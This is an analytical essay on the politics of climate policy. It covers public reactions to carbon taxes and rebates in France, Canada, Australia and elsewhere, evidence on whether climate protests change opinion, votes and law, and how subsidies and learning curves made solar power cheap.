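France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 at €7 a tonne. By 2018 it had reached €44.60, and the government planned to raise it to €86.20 by 2022. Most of the extra revenue went into the general budget. Fuel prices were already high, and the government had recently abolished most of its wealth tax. In November 2018 hundreds of thousands of protesters, wearing the fluorescent vests that French motorists must carry, began blocking roundabouts and motorway tolls. By the end of the year the government had abandoned the planned increases.

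In *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022), the economists Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre tested whether people would have accepted a carbon tax that returned the money to them. They surveyed about 3,000 French people in February and March 2019, while the protests continued. The plan they described would raise the tax by €50 a tonne, adding €0.11 to the price of a litre of petrol, and pay every adult €110 a year. Counting petrol alone, an adult would have to buy more than 1,000 litres a year to lose money. Douenne and Fabre estimated from household spending data that 70% of households would gain, but only 14% of respondents thought theirs would, and only 10% approved of the plan.

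Correcting this mistake proved difficult. In an earlier draft, *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs* (2020), Douenne and Fabre describe telling people whether a household with their heating, home and car would probably gain, and informing them that such estimates were right five times out of six. Only 12% of those who had wrongly expected to lose came to believe they would gain. People gave more weight to estimates that they would lose. This could be motivated reasoning, but distrust would have the same effect. Someone who had watched the government keep the revenue from the last tax had good reason to doubt a promised payment.

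Douenne and Fabre randomly varied which people with similar incomes would qualify for a payment. They estimated that people became 50 percentage points more likely to accept the tax if they believed they would gain from it. Believing that it would cut emissions added about 40 points.

The 10% approval rate partly reflects the survey's timing. In other polls, before and after the protests, about half of French people accepted an unspecified increase in the carbon tax.

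### Canada's unnoticed rebates

In 2019 Canada's federal government imposed a carbon charge of C$20 a tonne in provinces that had no adequate carbon price of their own. From the start, it returned the revenue to the province it came from, mostly as payments to households. The parliamentary budget office estimated that 80% of households would receive more than they paid.

Matto Mildenberger, Erick Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) surveyed the same Canadians five times between February 2019 and May 2020. Soon after the first rebates, only 55% of respondents in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan knew they had received one. On average, respondents underestimated its size by about a third in Ontario and 40% in Saskatchewan. Over the five surveys, support for carbon pricing hardly changed in Ontario and rose by five points in Saskatchewan, to 32%. The 2035 Initiative's summary of the research, *Rebate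 schemes haven't fixed the politics of carbon pricing*, concludes that rebates had not increased support in Canada or Switzerland, "at least not yet".

Switzerland has had longer to make its rebate known. Since 2008 it has returned part of its carbon tax to residents as a discount on their health insurance, but 85% of the Swiss respondents did not know they received it.

The researchers also showed half of their respondents in Ontario and Saskatchewan their true rebate on a tax form. These people raised their estimates of the rebate but did not become more supportive, and even became more likely to think they paid more in tax than they got back, especially if they supported the Conservatives, who opposed the charge. Perhaps a few hundred dollars seemed small compared with what they thought they were paying. In Switzerland, similar information slightly raised support for the existing tax but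 not for an increase.

From July 2022 the Canadian government paid the rebate into bank accounts four times a year, which made it easier to notice. By 2024 the charge had risen to C$80 a tonne and a family of four in Ontario received C$1,120 a year. But inflation had made every price rise unpopular, and the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, had made "axe the tax" his main slogan. In October 2023 the Liberal government exempted heating oil for three years, which made it harder to argue that the charge left most households better off. Mark Carney became Liberal prime minister in March 2025. He kept the carbon price on heavy industry but set the consumer charge to zero from 1 April, and won an election four weeks later.

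### Australia's repeal and the EU's delay

Australia began charging large emitters A$23 a tonne in July 2012. The treasury expected this to cost the average household A$9.90 a week, and the government gave back an average of A$10.10 through tax cuts and higher benefits. But before the 2010 election the prime minister, Julia Gillard, had said there would be no carbon tax under her government, so opponents could attack the charge as a broken promise as well as a cost. Tony Abbott won the 2013 election after promising to repeal the charge, and parliament repealed it in July 2014.

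Abbott also promised to keep the tax cuts and pension increases that Gillard had introduced as compensation. Voters therefore had little reason to defend the charge, since they could get rid of it and keep the compensation. The election was not a referendum on carbon pricing, however, because Gillard's Labor Party had also replaced its leader twice in just over three years.

In November 2025, EU governments agreed to delay a carbon price on heating and road fuels from 2027 to 2028, after Poland and several other countries pressed for a delay. The EU had agreed on the policy in 2023, with a fund of up to €65 billion to help vulnerable households and small businesses. No one had paid the carbon price yet, so the governments were reacting to an expected backlash. They may be right to expect one, but politicians often underestimate public support for climate policy.

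### Carbon prices that lasted

Sweden's carbon tax began in 1991 at roughly €25 a tonne and rose gradually to more than €100. The government introduced it alongside large income tax cuts and lower energy taxes, so people did not experience it simply as a new cost. Many homes got their heat from district networks, which could switch from oil to wood waste without residents doing anything. Even so, when fuel prices jumped in 2022, Sweden cut taxes on petrol and diesel.

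British Columbia introduced a carbon tax in 2008 at C$10 a tonne and used the revenue to cut other taxes. The opposition New Democrats campaigned against it in the 2009 election and lost. Brian Murray and Nicholas Rivers (2015) reviewed the polls and found that most residents opposed the tax at first, but a majority supported it three years later. It helped that a centre-right party had introduced the tax, because the politicians most likely to attack a new tax were defending this one. The New Democrats later won power and raised the tax to C$80. Despite years of public acceptance, they then abolished it for consumers on the same day that Carney ended the federal charge.

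Voters in Washington State rejected carbon taxes in 2016 and 2018. Their legislature created a carbon market anyway, and from 2023 fuel suppliers had to buy permits, whose cost they could pass on to drivers. In November 2024 about 62% of voters chose to keep the market. By then the state was spending the revenue on buses and ferries, and hundreds of thousands of lower-income households had just received a $200 credit on their electricity bills. Political scientists use the term *policy feedback* when a policy changes who has an interest in it, and therefore how much support it later gets. This may have helped the market survive, since repeal would have taken away benefits people already had. But the market's defenders also had far more campaign money than its opponents, whereas in 2018 oil companies spent about $30 million to defeat the proposed tax.

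### How people who lose from a policy vote

National elections are poor evidence about any single policy, because voters have many reasons for their choice. Two studies instead compared people who bore the cost of a policy with similar people who did not.

In 2009 Ontario's Liberal government passed a law that guaranteed developers a fixed price for wind power and took away local councils' power to refuse turbines. In a poll the next year, 90% of Ontarians supported wind energy in their region. *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (Stokes, 2015) compared voting districts that had turbines, or plans for them, with similar districts that did not. Developers had chosen sites mainly for wind rather than local politics, so the comparison was fairly reliable. In the 2011 election, the Liberals' share of the vote fell by 4–10% near turbines, and the effect extended about 3 km from them. The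 same voters hardly punished the federal Liberals, who had no role in the law.

Stokes estimated that the Liberals lost 6,050 votes because of turbines, about one in every 700 cast. But they fell one seat short of a majority, journalists blamed rural anger about wind power, and the government stopped approving new turbines. A small group of opponents, concentrated in a few places, had more influence than the 90% of poll respondents who approved.

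Opposition of this kind is not inevitable. Canadian Manufacturing's *Let's create climate policy that will survive elections* reports that residents surveyed in Ontario were three times as likely to oppose local wind turbines as those in Nova Scotia. In Nova Scotia, Conservatives had introduced wind energy, and opinion did not divide along party lines.

The second study, *The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues, 2024), surveyed car owners in Milan. In July 2018 the city's centre-left mayor had announced a ban on older, more polluting cars in an area where 97% of residents live. Owners of banned cars reported a median loss of €3,750, about 17% of a typical resident's yearly income.

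The ban covered certain older diesel cars, but not newer diesels or petrol cars built to the same emission standard as the banned ones. Colantone and colleagues took the difference in voting between diesel and petrol owners among the older cars and subtracted the same difference among the newer ones. They estimated that owning a banned car made people 13.5 percentage points more likely, on average, to vote for Lega in the European election of May 2019. The estimates ranged from 9 to 18 points. Lega, a right-wing populist party, led the opposition to the ban, and about 24% of the whole sample voted for it.

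These drivers had not turned against environmentalism. They were as likely as other owners to want Italy to become climate neutral by 2050, and more likely to show interest in paying to plant a tree. But they seem to have resented paying so much more than their neighbours for cleaner air that benefits everyone.

Drivers who received compensation from the city were no more likely to vote for Lega than drivers unaffected by the ban. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that compensation prevented the backlash. People had to apply for the money, and those who did may have been less angry with the city to begin with. The first round was also open only to people on low incomes, and some recipients were paid after the election.

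### Which beliefs go with support

Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Climate Change*, surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries that produce 72% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. In nearly every country, at least three-quarters called climate change an important problem. Support for a carbon tax was much lower, and depended heavily on what the government would do with the money:

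| Use of the carbon tax revenue | Support in high-income countries | Support in middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental infrastructure | 63% | 75% |
| Lower income taxes | 57% | 69% |
| Payments to the poorest households | 54% | 73% |
| Equal payments to all households | 38% | 61% |
| Lower corporate taxes | 37% | 58% |

The middle-income figures are probably too high, because the online samples there included too many educated, urban people. Equal payments, which many economists recommend, came almost last in both groups. In high-income countries, only 22% thought poor people would gain from a tax with equal payments, while 33% thought rich people would.

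Three beliefs best predicted support for the main policies in the survey: whether the policies would reduce emissions and air pollution (24% of the differences in support), whether the person's own household would lose from them (about 15%), and whether poor people would lose (8%). Worry about climate change accounted for only 4%, and knowing that it is real and caused by humans accounted for 2%.

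People who dislike a policy may tell themselves that it is unfair and ineffective, so these figures don't show that such beliefs cause the opposition. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues therefore randomly assigned some respondents to watch a video about the damage climate change would do in their country, and others to watch one about how three policies work and whom they affect. The video about damage made people more willing to donate and sign a petition, but hardly changed their views on policy. The video about policies increased support for those policies. This is some of the best evidence that more awareness of the problem would do little to raise support for carbon taxes, although none of the respondents had to pay the taxes they were judging.

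### Shallow support or bad design?

If public support for climate action is shallow, people should turn against almost any policy with a visible cost, even when they know they gain from it overall. If the problem is instead badly designed policies, opposition should come mainly from people who lose, or wrongly think they do, and should shrink when governments compensate them in a way they notice.

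Milan fits the second account well, since the drivers who lost money changed their votes but not their views on the environment. France fits it partly. The government kept the money, but people also rejected a plan that would have returned it. Canada is the strongest evidence that support is shallow, because it followed the economists' advice fairly closely and still dropped its charge. Defenders of the policy can reply that the rebate was hard to see for the first three years, when many people formed their opinion of the charge.

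Both accounts give too little weight to political parties. Patrick Brown, who led Ontario's Conservatives until early 2018, had a comfortable lead in the polls while supporting a carbon tax. After he resigned over allegations of sexual misconduct, the party chose Doug Ford, who campaigned against carbon pricing and won easily. Many Conservative voters apparently tolerated a carbon tax until their leaders told them to oppose it. If so, a carbon price may last longer where the main opposition party has agreed to it than where the rebate is largest.

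The EU's new carbon price will allow a better test if it starts in 2028. Governments can spend much of the revenue as they choose, so some may pay households directly while others insulate homes or subsidise electric cars. Researchers could use fuel bills to work out who gains or loses, and survey the same people before and after the price begins. The most informative group would be people who gain, have already received the money and know where it came from. If they oppose the price as strongly as those who lose, better compensation won't be enough to keep people's support. If they oppose it only in countries where a major party campaigns for repeal, party conflict is the more likely cause of their opposition.

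## Does protest turn concern into policy?

Politicians can usually ignore voters' wish for more climate action with little political risk, and protesters try to increase that risk. The yellow vests did so within a few weeks, but they were protesting against a carbon tax. It is much less clear that protests for stronger climate policy have been as successful.

News of a march could change votes by persuading people who were unconcerned, or by leading people who already care to rank climate change above other issues. Protesters can also press officials and companies directly, by blocking a pipeline until investors give up or by going on strike. A strike would lose its force if AI could do the strikers' jobs. A disruptive group may also make moderate campaigners look reasonable by comparison, which sociologists call a positive *radical flank effect*. The effect is negative if the disruption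 puts people off the whole movement.

### The school strikes

In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, then 15, began skipping school to sit outside the Swedish parliament. Other pupils copied her, and by the following spring the movement, Fridays for Future, was organising strikes around the world. In Germany, about 300,000 people joined the first global strike on 15 March 2019. That year the share of Germans who named environmental protection as one of the country's most pressing issues rose from around 10% to almost 60%. Germany had also just had a severe drought, so the rise can't be attributed to the strikes alone.

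Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*, tried to isolate the effect of the strikes. They estimated how many people from each German county took part by using mobile phone data to detect unusual travel towards nearly 4,000 protests. They then compared these estimates with the change in each county's Green vote since the previous election. Where participation was one standard deviation higher, a fairly large difference between counties, the Greens gained an extra 0.76 percentage points, or about 5% of the 15.4% they had won before.

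Counties where support for the Greens was already growing might also have sent more people to the strikes. Fabel and colleagues therefore compared places where it rained unusually hard on 15 March 2019 with places where it didn't, since rain keeps protesters at home whatever their politics. They estimated a gain of 0.43 points, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 0.85. So the strikes probably won votes for the Greens, but not many. Clean Energy Wire reports an earlier estimate from the same project that the strikes accounted for about 7% of the party's gains between 2019 and 2021. These comparisons would miss any effect that was equally strong everywhere, for example from national television news.

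The strikers seem to have persuaded their parents. In a survey of more than 76,000 people, respondents were more likely to switch to the Greens where local strikes were bigger, but only if they lived with children. Turnout hardly changed, so the Greens mostly took votes from other parties.

António Valentim compared places with and without strikes, before and after the strikes began. He estimated that local strikes raised the Green vote in the 2021 federal election by about 2.2 points, and that repeated strikes raised it further, according to the Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026). The fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has an interest in such results. Hussain, Shamsi and Sinha (2024) found that strikes before the 2019 European elections raised support for Green parties, but that support for the radical right also rose.

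Protest also has a small effect on opinion. Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, used a large year-round German survey to compare people interviewed just before 17 widely reported protests with people interviewed just after. The share concerned about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher in the two weeks after a protest, and there was still an increase four to six weeks later. The gain came from people who had not been concerned at all. But about four-fifths of Germans were concerned before any of these protests. The effect shrank by about 1.4 points for every ten-point rise in prior concern, so protests that raise awareness can achieve little in a country where nearly everyone is already worried.

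### Does disruption help or hurt?

Brehm and Gruhl found that concern rose by 1.6 points after civil disobedience and by 1.0 after school strikes, a difference that could be due to chance. In most of the civil disobedience they studied, activists blocked coal mines or a power plant, which inconvenienced few members of the public. British groups chose more visible targets. Extinction Rebellion, founded in 2018, blocked bridges and junctions in central London. Just Stop Oil began in 2022 and wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Its activists disrupted sports events, threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* and climbed gantries over the M25, London's orbital motorway, to stop traffic.

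*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people supported a movement less when its members did things like blocking highways or vandalising property. In five of the six, they also became less supportive of its cause. Earlier research had found that such actions attract attention and put pressure on institutions, so activists may have to choose between attention and public support.

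The same might not be true of other groups in the movement. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) asked about 1,650 people to read about an invented climate group. In one version it held peaceful marches, and in another its members damaged oil companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. Support for the moderate group averaged 73 out of 100 among people who had read about the damage and stone-throwing, and 69 among the rest. The study also varied how radical the first group's demands were, but this made no difference to support for the moderate group.

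Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, looked for the same effect outside the laboratory by surveying 1,415 British adults shortly before and after Just Stop Oil's week of M25 protests in November 2022. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the results in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate campaign group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. But the COP27 climate conference was going on at the same time, and people who followed the news more closely that fortnight would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and climate change, which could also explain the link.

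A much larger experiment, with 8,001 French adults, found no such benefit. It tested reactions to protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure, and *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that the more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the group and for climate policies. In Germany, Joly and colleagues (2025) found that people disliked road blockades but did not significantly change their minds about the activists' goals.

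| Study | Support for a moderate group | Support for the cause or its policies |
|---|---|---|
| *The activist's dilemma* | Not reported | Fell in five of six experiments |
| Simpson and colleagues | Up 4 points out of 100 | No change |
| Social Change Lab | Up 2.6 points | Rose, but no link to awareness of Just Stop Oil |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | No increase | Fell |
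| Joly and colleagues | Not reported | No significant change |

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured a positive result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which made the contrast hard to miss. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen found both positive and negative flank effects, and negative ones were more likely when radicals used violence, according to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*. The French result deserves the most weight on policy support, because the experiment was large and the researchers registered their plan in advance. But it measured reactions immediately after people learned of a protest, and irritation may fade sooner than awareness.

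Disruptive groups also have little control over what people hear about them. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) found that British newspapers mentioned Just Stop Oil far more often than larger groups such as Greenpeace, but mostly in articles about disorder or crime. The *Daily Mail* used the term "eco-zealots" in about a third of the articles that mentioned the group. Berglund and colleagues concluded that Just Stop Oil had not turned the public against climate policy and had done little to raise awareness, which was already very high. The group's one clear success was getting politicians to talk about oil and gas licences.

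### From opinion to law

Researchers have often measured how protest affects opinion, but rarely how it affects law. In *The Impacts of Climate Activism*, Thomas-Walters, Scheuch and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 studies and rated the evidence for activism's effects as strong for public opinion and media coverage, moderate for votes and what politicians say, and only suggestive for policy and emissions. Thomas-Walters's caution about policy is more convincing because she is herself an Extinction Rebellion activist, as Grist notes.

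One of the few attempts to quantify protest's effect on policy looks at Insulate Britain, a group that blocked motorways in 2021 to demand home insulation. The estimate, reported by the activist resource site Commons Library, was a 10% chance that the group had brought forward a government insulation scheme by about a year. That is an expected gain of a little over a month.

Older American studies disagree about how much protest affects legislation. The Climate Emergency Fund cites Jon Agnone, who studied US environmental laws from 1960 to 1998 and found that each extra protest covered by *The New York Times* raised the chance of a new law by 1.2%. It also cites Susan Olzak and Sarah Soule, who found that protests led Congress to hold more hearings on the environment but had little effect on the laws it passed. None of this work can fully rule out that more people protest when they sense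 that a law is likely to pass.

Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy (2023) avoided that problem by using rain again, this time on the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970, when millions of Americans attended rallies and teach-ins. Where the weather was bad that day, people were less supportive of environmental spending years later, and birth defects, which pollution can cause, were more common in the 1980s. Rain on other days that spring had no such effect. This is some of the best evidence that a protest can have lasting effects beyond changing opinion. The study doesn't identify which laws or local decisions were responsible, though, and cleaner local air is an easier goal than a stable climate.

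Direct pressure on particular projects has a better record. Opponents stopped or delayed roughly a quarter of the fossil fuel projects targeted in several hundred campaigns around the world, although some of those projects would have failed without any protest. Cancelling one mine may do little for the climate if another opens elsewhere.

Courts can also turn concern into policy. Young activists were among those who challenged Germany's climate law, and in 2021 the constitutional court ruled it inadequate. Within months the government moved its target for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The Loop, a political science blog, lists the ruling among the developments that followed the school strikes. But the judges were applying the constitution, and might have reached the same decision without the strikes.

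### Britain in 2019

Supporters of disruption cite Britain most often, because the law changed so soon after the protests. For about ten days in April 2019, Extinction Rebellion occupied several sites in central London, and police arrested more than 1,000 people. The share of Britons who named the environment among the country's top three issues rose from 17% to 29%. On 1 May the House of Commons declared a climate emergency. On 27 June Britain became the first large economy to make net-zero emissions by 2050 a legal duty, replacing a target of an 80% cut.

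The sequence looks like weaker evidence for the effect of protest when we include earlier events. The government asked its official climate advisers about a net-zero target in October 2018, a week after the IPCC published its report on 1.5°C and two weeks before Extinction Rebellion's public launch. The advisers recommended 2050 on 2 May 2019, the day after the emergency declaration, and must have done nearly all of the work before the April protests. The declaration was not binding. Extinction Rebellion had demanded net zero by 2025, which the government never considered. The prime minister, Theresa May, announced her resignation in May, so she had good reason to want an achievement to leave behind.

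The protests could still have mattered, because the government could easily have shelved its advisers' report. Philip Hammond, the finance minister, warned May that the target would cost more than £1 trillion. May overruled him, and the Commons approved the target without a formal vote. High public concern may have made that easier. But the school strikes, a prime-time David Attenborough documentary on climate change and the IPCC's report all came within the same few months, so nobody can tell from the dates what would have happened without Extinction Rebellion.

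### Smaller crowds and longer sentences

Mass climate protest peaked in September 2019, when organisers counted more than six million strikers worldwide in one week. A few months later, Covid-19 led many countries to close schools and ban large gatherings, and the movement never regained its size. Smaller groups that relied on civil disobedience then took over in Western Europe, as Bitschnau (2024) describes in *Seeking attention, provoking reactance*. In the United States, slightly fewer people reported taking part in climate activism in 2023 than in 2021, according to Pew Research Center (2023).

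The change of tactics was partly a response to media coverage. In April 2023 Extinction Rebellion held a large, lawful gathering in London that drew at least a hundred times as many people as Just Stop Oil's biggest protest. Berglund and colleagues found that it still got less coverage than Just Stop Oil's actions that month.

The new tactics were unpopular, however. DW's *Why are young German voters abandoning the Greens?* reports a 2023 survey in which more than 60% of young Germans said climate protests were too radical and spread panic, almost twice as many as in 2021. The Greens' share of the vote in European elections fell from 20.5% in 2019 to 11.9% in 2024, so any electoral gain from the school strikes was short-lived. The protesters were at most part of the reason for the fall, because by then the party had spent more than two years in government and had passed a divisive law on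 home heating.

Governments also made protest riskier. In 2022 the British parliament made blocking a road punishable by prison and set a maximum sentence of ten years for causing a public nuisance. The next year it created offences of locking oneself to objects and interfering with major roads and other infrastructure. In July 2024 a judge sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to four or five years for planning the M25 protests that Social Change Lab had studied. The Court of Appeal later reduced the terms to between two and a half and four years. German activists have also received longer prison sentences, according to Table.Media's *Climate strike* (2024).

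Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests because it had won. The Labour government elected the previous year had promised not to license exploration of new oil and gas fields. The group had made licences a more prominent issue, but Labour had other reasons for the policy, since the International Energy Agency had concluded in 2021 that the world could reach net zero by 2050 without approving any new fields. With several members in prison, the group also had strong reasons to stop whether or not it had won.

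### Following protest through to a decision

Most existing studies cover only opinion polls or elections. Researchers could extend the German rainfall comparison to local councils, which decide on cycle lanes, heating networks and the insulation of public buildings, and publish their budgets. If councils where rain spoiled the first strikes later spent as much on these measures as other councils did, the strikes probably changed votes without changing local policy. Researchers would need to combine data from many strike days, preferably in several countries, because even the effect on votes was barely detectable from one rainy day.

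Protest's effect on national laws is harder to measure, since a whole country gets the same law whatever the weather in each town. Betting markets could help, as they did in the study of lobbying on the Waxman-Markey bill. If a pending bill's odds rose when a march was larger than expected and fell when one was smaller, that would at least show that people with money at stake believed protest was changing the bill's chances.

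The best evidence for Britain in 2019 is probably in the government's files. Cabinet papers normally become public after about 20 years, so around 2040 historians should be able to check whether ministers discussed the protests when they chose the target, and whether May had already decided before protesters blocked the first bridge.

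## Did cheap clean energy do what awareness did not?

Emissions have grown about half as fast since 2016 as they did before, but the public has not become much more alarmed. About the same share of people worldwide called climate change a very serious threat in 2025 as in 2019. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, however, became cheaper. On one view, this slowed the growth in emissions by giving people who don't worry about the climate a reason to switch, and by creating companies that would lobby to keep clean-energy policies in place.

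If this is right, cheap technology can get around free-riding, because even a free-riding country will make the emissions cuts that pay for themselves at home. But somebody has to pay for the technology while it is still expensive.

### How learning rates work

For some products, cost falls by roughly the same percentage each time cumulative production, the total amount ever made, doubles. That percentage is the *learning rate*. Theodore Wright, an aerospace engineer, described the pattern in aircraft manufacturing in 1936. The formula is:

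*C* = *C*₀ × (*x*/*x*₀)^(−*b*)

*C*₀ is the starting cost, *x*₀ is cumulative output at the start, and *x* is cumulative output now. Each doubling of output multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−*b*). At a learning rate of 20%, *b* is about 0.32, and ten doublings reduce the cost by about 89%, because 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11. At 10%, ten doublings reduce it by about 65%. If the $40 emissions cut in the ten-country example became 20% cheaper with each doubling, it would cost less than $10 after seven doublings, and each country would make the cut without a treaty.

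According to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, the price of solar panels fell from $106 to $0.38 per watt between 1976 and 2019, while the world's cumulative capacity doubled almost 21 times. That implies a learning rate of about 24%, meaning that the price fell by about 24% with each doubling. The article gives 19.3% from the same numbers because it uses the wrong value for the exponent *b*. At that rate, panels would still have cost about $1.20 per watt in 2019. The average learning rate across published studies is about 20%.

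If production causes the fall in cost, a government can make a technology cheap by paying people to buy it early. If costs simply fall with time, early subsidies achieve much less. Our World in Data cites a study of the Second World War, when governments ordered more weapons because of the war rather than because weapons had become cheaper. The study found that prices fell faster as production grew, and that the fall slowed when the war ended. For solar, the two explanations are hard to separate because production has grown so steadily. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, consider it an open question which explanation gives better forecasts.

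### What clean power costs now

*Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (International Renewable Energy Agency, 2026) gives the average cost of electricity from new plants over their lifetime. The trade site SolarQuarter (2026) lists the agency's figures for how far wind and solar costs have fallen, and gives the figure for batteries in a separate article.

| Technology | Cost per megawatt-hour in 2025 | Fall in cost since 2010 |
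|---|---|---|
| Solar | $44 | 89% |
| Onshore wind | $33 | 71% |
| Offshore wind | $78 | 63% |
| Battery storage | – | Almost 95% |

These averages leave out the cost of supplying power when there is no sun or wind, but batteries are making that cheaper too. Nearly a quarter of new large solar farms now come with batteries, and SolarQuarter reports that in the best locations they can supply power around the clock for less than $85 per megawatt-hour.

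Solar power cost the same in 2025 as in 2024, so its cost may no longer fall as fast as it once did. Baumgärtner and Farmer still expect it to cost between $8 and $15 by 2050, depending on how quickly the world builds more. They are less hopeful about wind power, which they expect to stay above about $35 because only the turbines have become cheaper. The other costs of a wind farm, such as foundations, grid connections and permits, have not fallen in almost three decades. IRENA's average for wind is already below $35, but China pulls it down by building three-quarters of new capacity very cheaply.

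World electricity demand rose by 849 terawatt-hours in 2025. Solar met 75% of the increase, and solar and wind together met 99%, according to the *Global Electricity Review 2026* from the energy think tank Ember.

At these prices, many people buy panels for reasons that have little to do with the climate. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of Chinese panels in 2024, more than a third of the country's generating capacity, mainly because grid electricity had become so expensive.

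### How solar became cheap

Nemet's *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* traces the technology's history through interviews with 75 people in 18 countries. Several countries contributed in turn, and in the early decades few of the people involved were trying to protect the climate.

Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, made the first practical solar cell in 1954. It wanted to power remote telephone equipment, according to the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Greg Nemet on Technological Change and How Solar Became Cheap*. After Arab oil producers cut off supplies in 1973, the US government spent a couple of billion dollars on solar research over ten years. That was less than 1% of its budget for energy independence, but it turned a field of a few dozen people into an industry. President Reagan then cut the solar budget by 90%.

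Japan, which also depended on imported oil, kept its own research programme going. Japanese electronics companies put tiny solar cells in calculators and watches, which forced them to make the cells very cheaply. In 1994 the government began paying half the cost of rooftop panels, and reduced its share to zero over ten years. About 200,000 households took part. The cost of an installation fell by more than 65% in the following decade, according to MacroPolo (2021).

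Germany then created a much larger market. From 2000, a law let anyone who installed solar panels sell the electricity at a fixed price for 20 years, an arrangement called a *feed-in tariff*. It raised the price paid for solar power from about 8.5 to 51 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Karapin's *Household Costs and Resistance to Germany's Energy Transition* (2020). The new price was more than ten times what solar power costs today. Sales quadrupled in the first year.

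Chinese entrepreneurs built factories to supply the Germans. Almost all of them had trained in Australia, many at a university laboratory in Sydney that had set records for efficient cells. One started in Wuxi with $5 million and second-hand equipment. Later, Chinese solar companies raised hundreds of millions of dollars on the New York Stock Exchange. China's central government took little interest at first, but from 2013 the country was also the world's largest buyer of panels.

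Nemet thinks the world could have had cheap solar power 15 or 20 years sooner. By his count, governments neglected the technology for about 35 years in total, including most of the 1960s and 1980s. China's economy began its fastest growth around 2002, powered mostly by coal.

### The minority that won the German subsidies

Awareness of climate change had little to do with the American and Japanese programmes, but it did matter in Germany. In 1986 the Chernobyl nuclear accident contaminated German vegetable gardens, and the German Physical Society warned of a climate catastrophe. Within two years, more than 70% of Germans opposed nuclear power. In a 1993 survey of 24 countries, Germans were the most concerned about global warming. Several dozen German cities made their utilities pay high prices for solar power before the national government did.

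A much smaller group pushed the 2000 law through. The Greens won only 6.7% of the vote in 1998 but entered government because the larger Social Democratic Party needed a partner. heise online's *Driver of the energy transition* names two members of parliament, Hans-Josef Fell of the Greens and Hermann Scheer of the Social Democrats, as the law's main champions. Scheer valued solar power partly because people could use it to avoid relying on the big utilities. Other Social Democrats wanted to protect jobs in the wind turbine industry.

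Fell and Scheer succeeded partly by compromising. Households paid most of the cost through their electricity bills, while heavy industry paid much less. This was hard on poorer families, but it removed a powerful opponent. It also helped that the utilities underestimated the threat. When parliament passed the first feed-in law in 1990, legislators expected it to help a few hundred megawatts of small hydropower, and the utilities were busy taking over East Germany's electricity supply. German politicians told Nemet that the utilities never believed solar would become significant.

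So a few committed people achieved a great deal without persuading most voters to put climate change first. They still needed other voters to accept the cost, which was probably easier in a country where so many worried about nuclear power and the climate. Free-riding can't easily explain what Germany did, since its consumers committed more than $200 billion to a technology that mostly benefited other countries. But the politicians also expected German companies to make the panels, and they might have been less generous if they had known that Chinese companies would take over the market.

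### Policies that create their own supporters

A feed-in tariff gives turbine makers, installers and farmers with solar panels a reason to defend it, an effect known as policy feedback. Jonas Meckling, Thomas Sterner and Gernot Wagner (2017) argued that governments should use this effect deliberately. They proposed that governments first subsidise clean technology, then rely on the resulting industries and lower costs to win support for stricter measures such as a carbon price.

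Germany's first feed-in law worked this way. In 1997 the government tried to cut the payments, and metalworkers, farmers and church groups joined environmentalists in a large demonstration. The proposal lost by one vote in committee. California had a similar fight in 2010, when oil companies paid for a ballot measure to suspend the state's climate law. Clean-technology investors helped outspend them, and about 62% of voters rejected the measure.

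An earlier study by Meckling and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the national and regional governments with a carbon price had first adopted subsidies or quotas for renewable power. This fits the theory, but governments that care about the climate might well adopt the easier policies first even if those did nothing to help the harder ones pass. And Sweden taxed carbon in 1991, before it had much of a wind or solar industry.

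Feedback can also strengthen the opponents of clean energy. Hanna Breetz, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2018) linked the politics of a technology to its position on the learning curve. While it is new and expensive, hardly anyone bothers to oppose it. Falling costs then make it easier to defend on economic grounds, but as it spreads, the total cost of subsidies grows, and established companies start to lose customers and fight back.

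Karapin found both kinds of feedback in Germany. The charge on electricity bills that paid for the tariffs stayed below half a cent per kilowatt-hour until 2003, then climbed to 6–7 cents by 2014. In 2013 it cost the average household €180. Parliament cut the rates for new solar installations by 30% in 2012, and in 2014 it voted to replace fixed prices with auctions for large projects. These changes slowed the growth of German solar power but did not undo the subsidies' effects. Panels were already cheap, and heise online reports that renewables' share of German electricity has risen from less than 6% to almost 60% in 25 years.

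### The Inflation Reduction Act

The largest test of policy feedback so far began in August 2022, when the US Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act without any Republican votes. The law relied on tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and the factories that make clean-energy equipment. By most counts, more than three-quarters of the factory investment that companies then announced was planned for districts represented by Republicans. Supporters hoped this would protect the law if Republicans took power.

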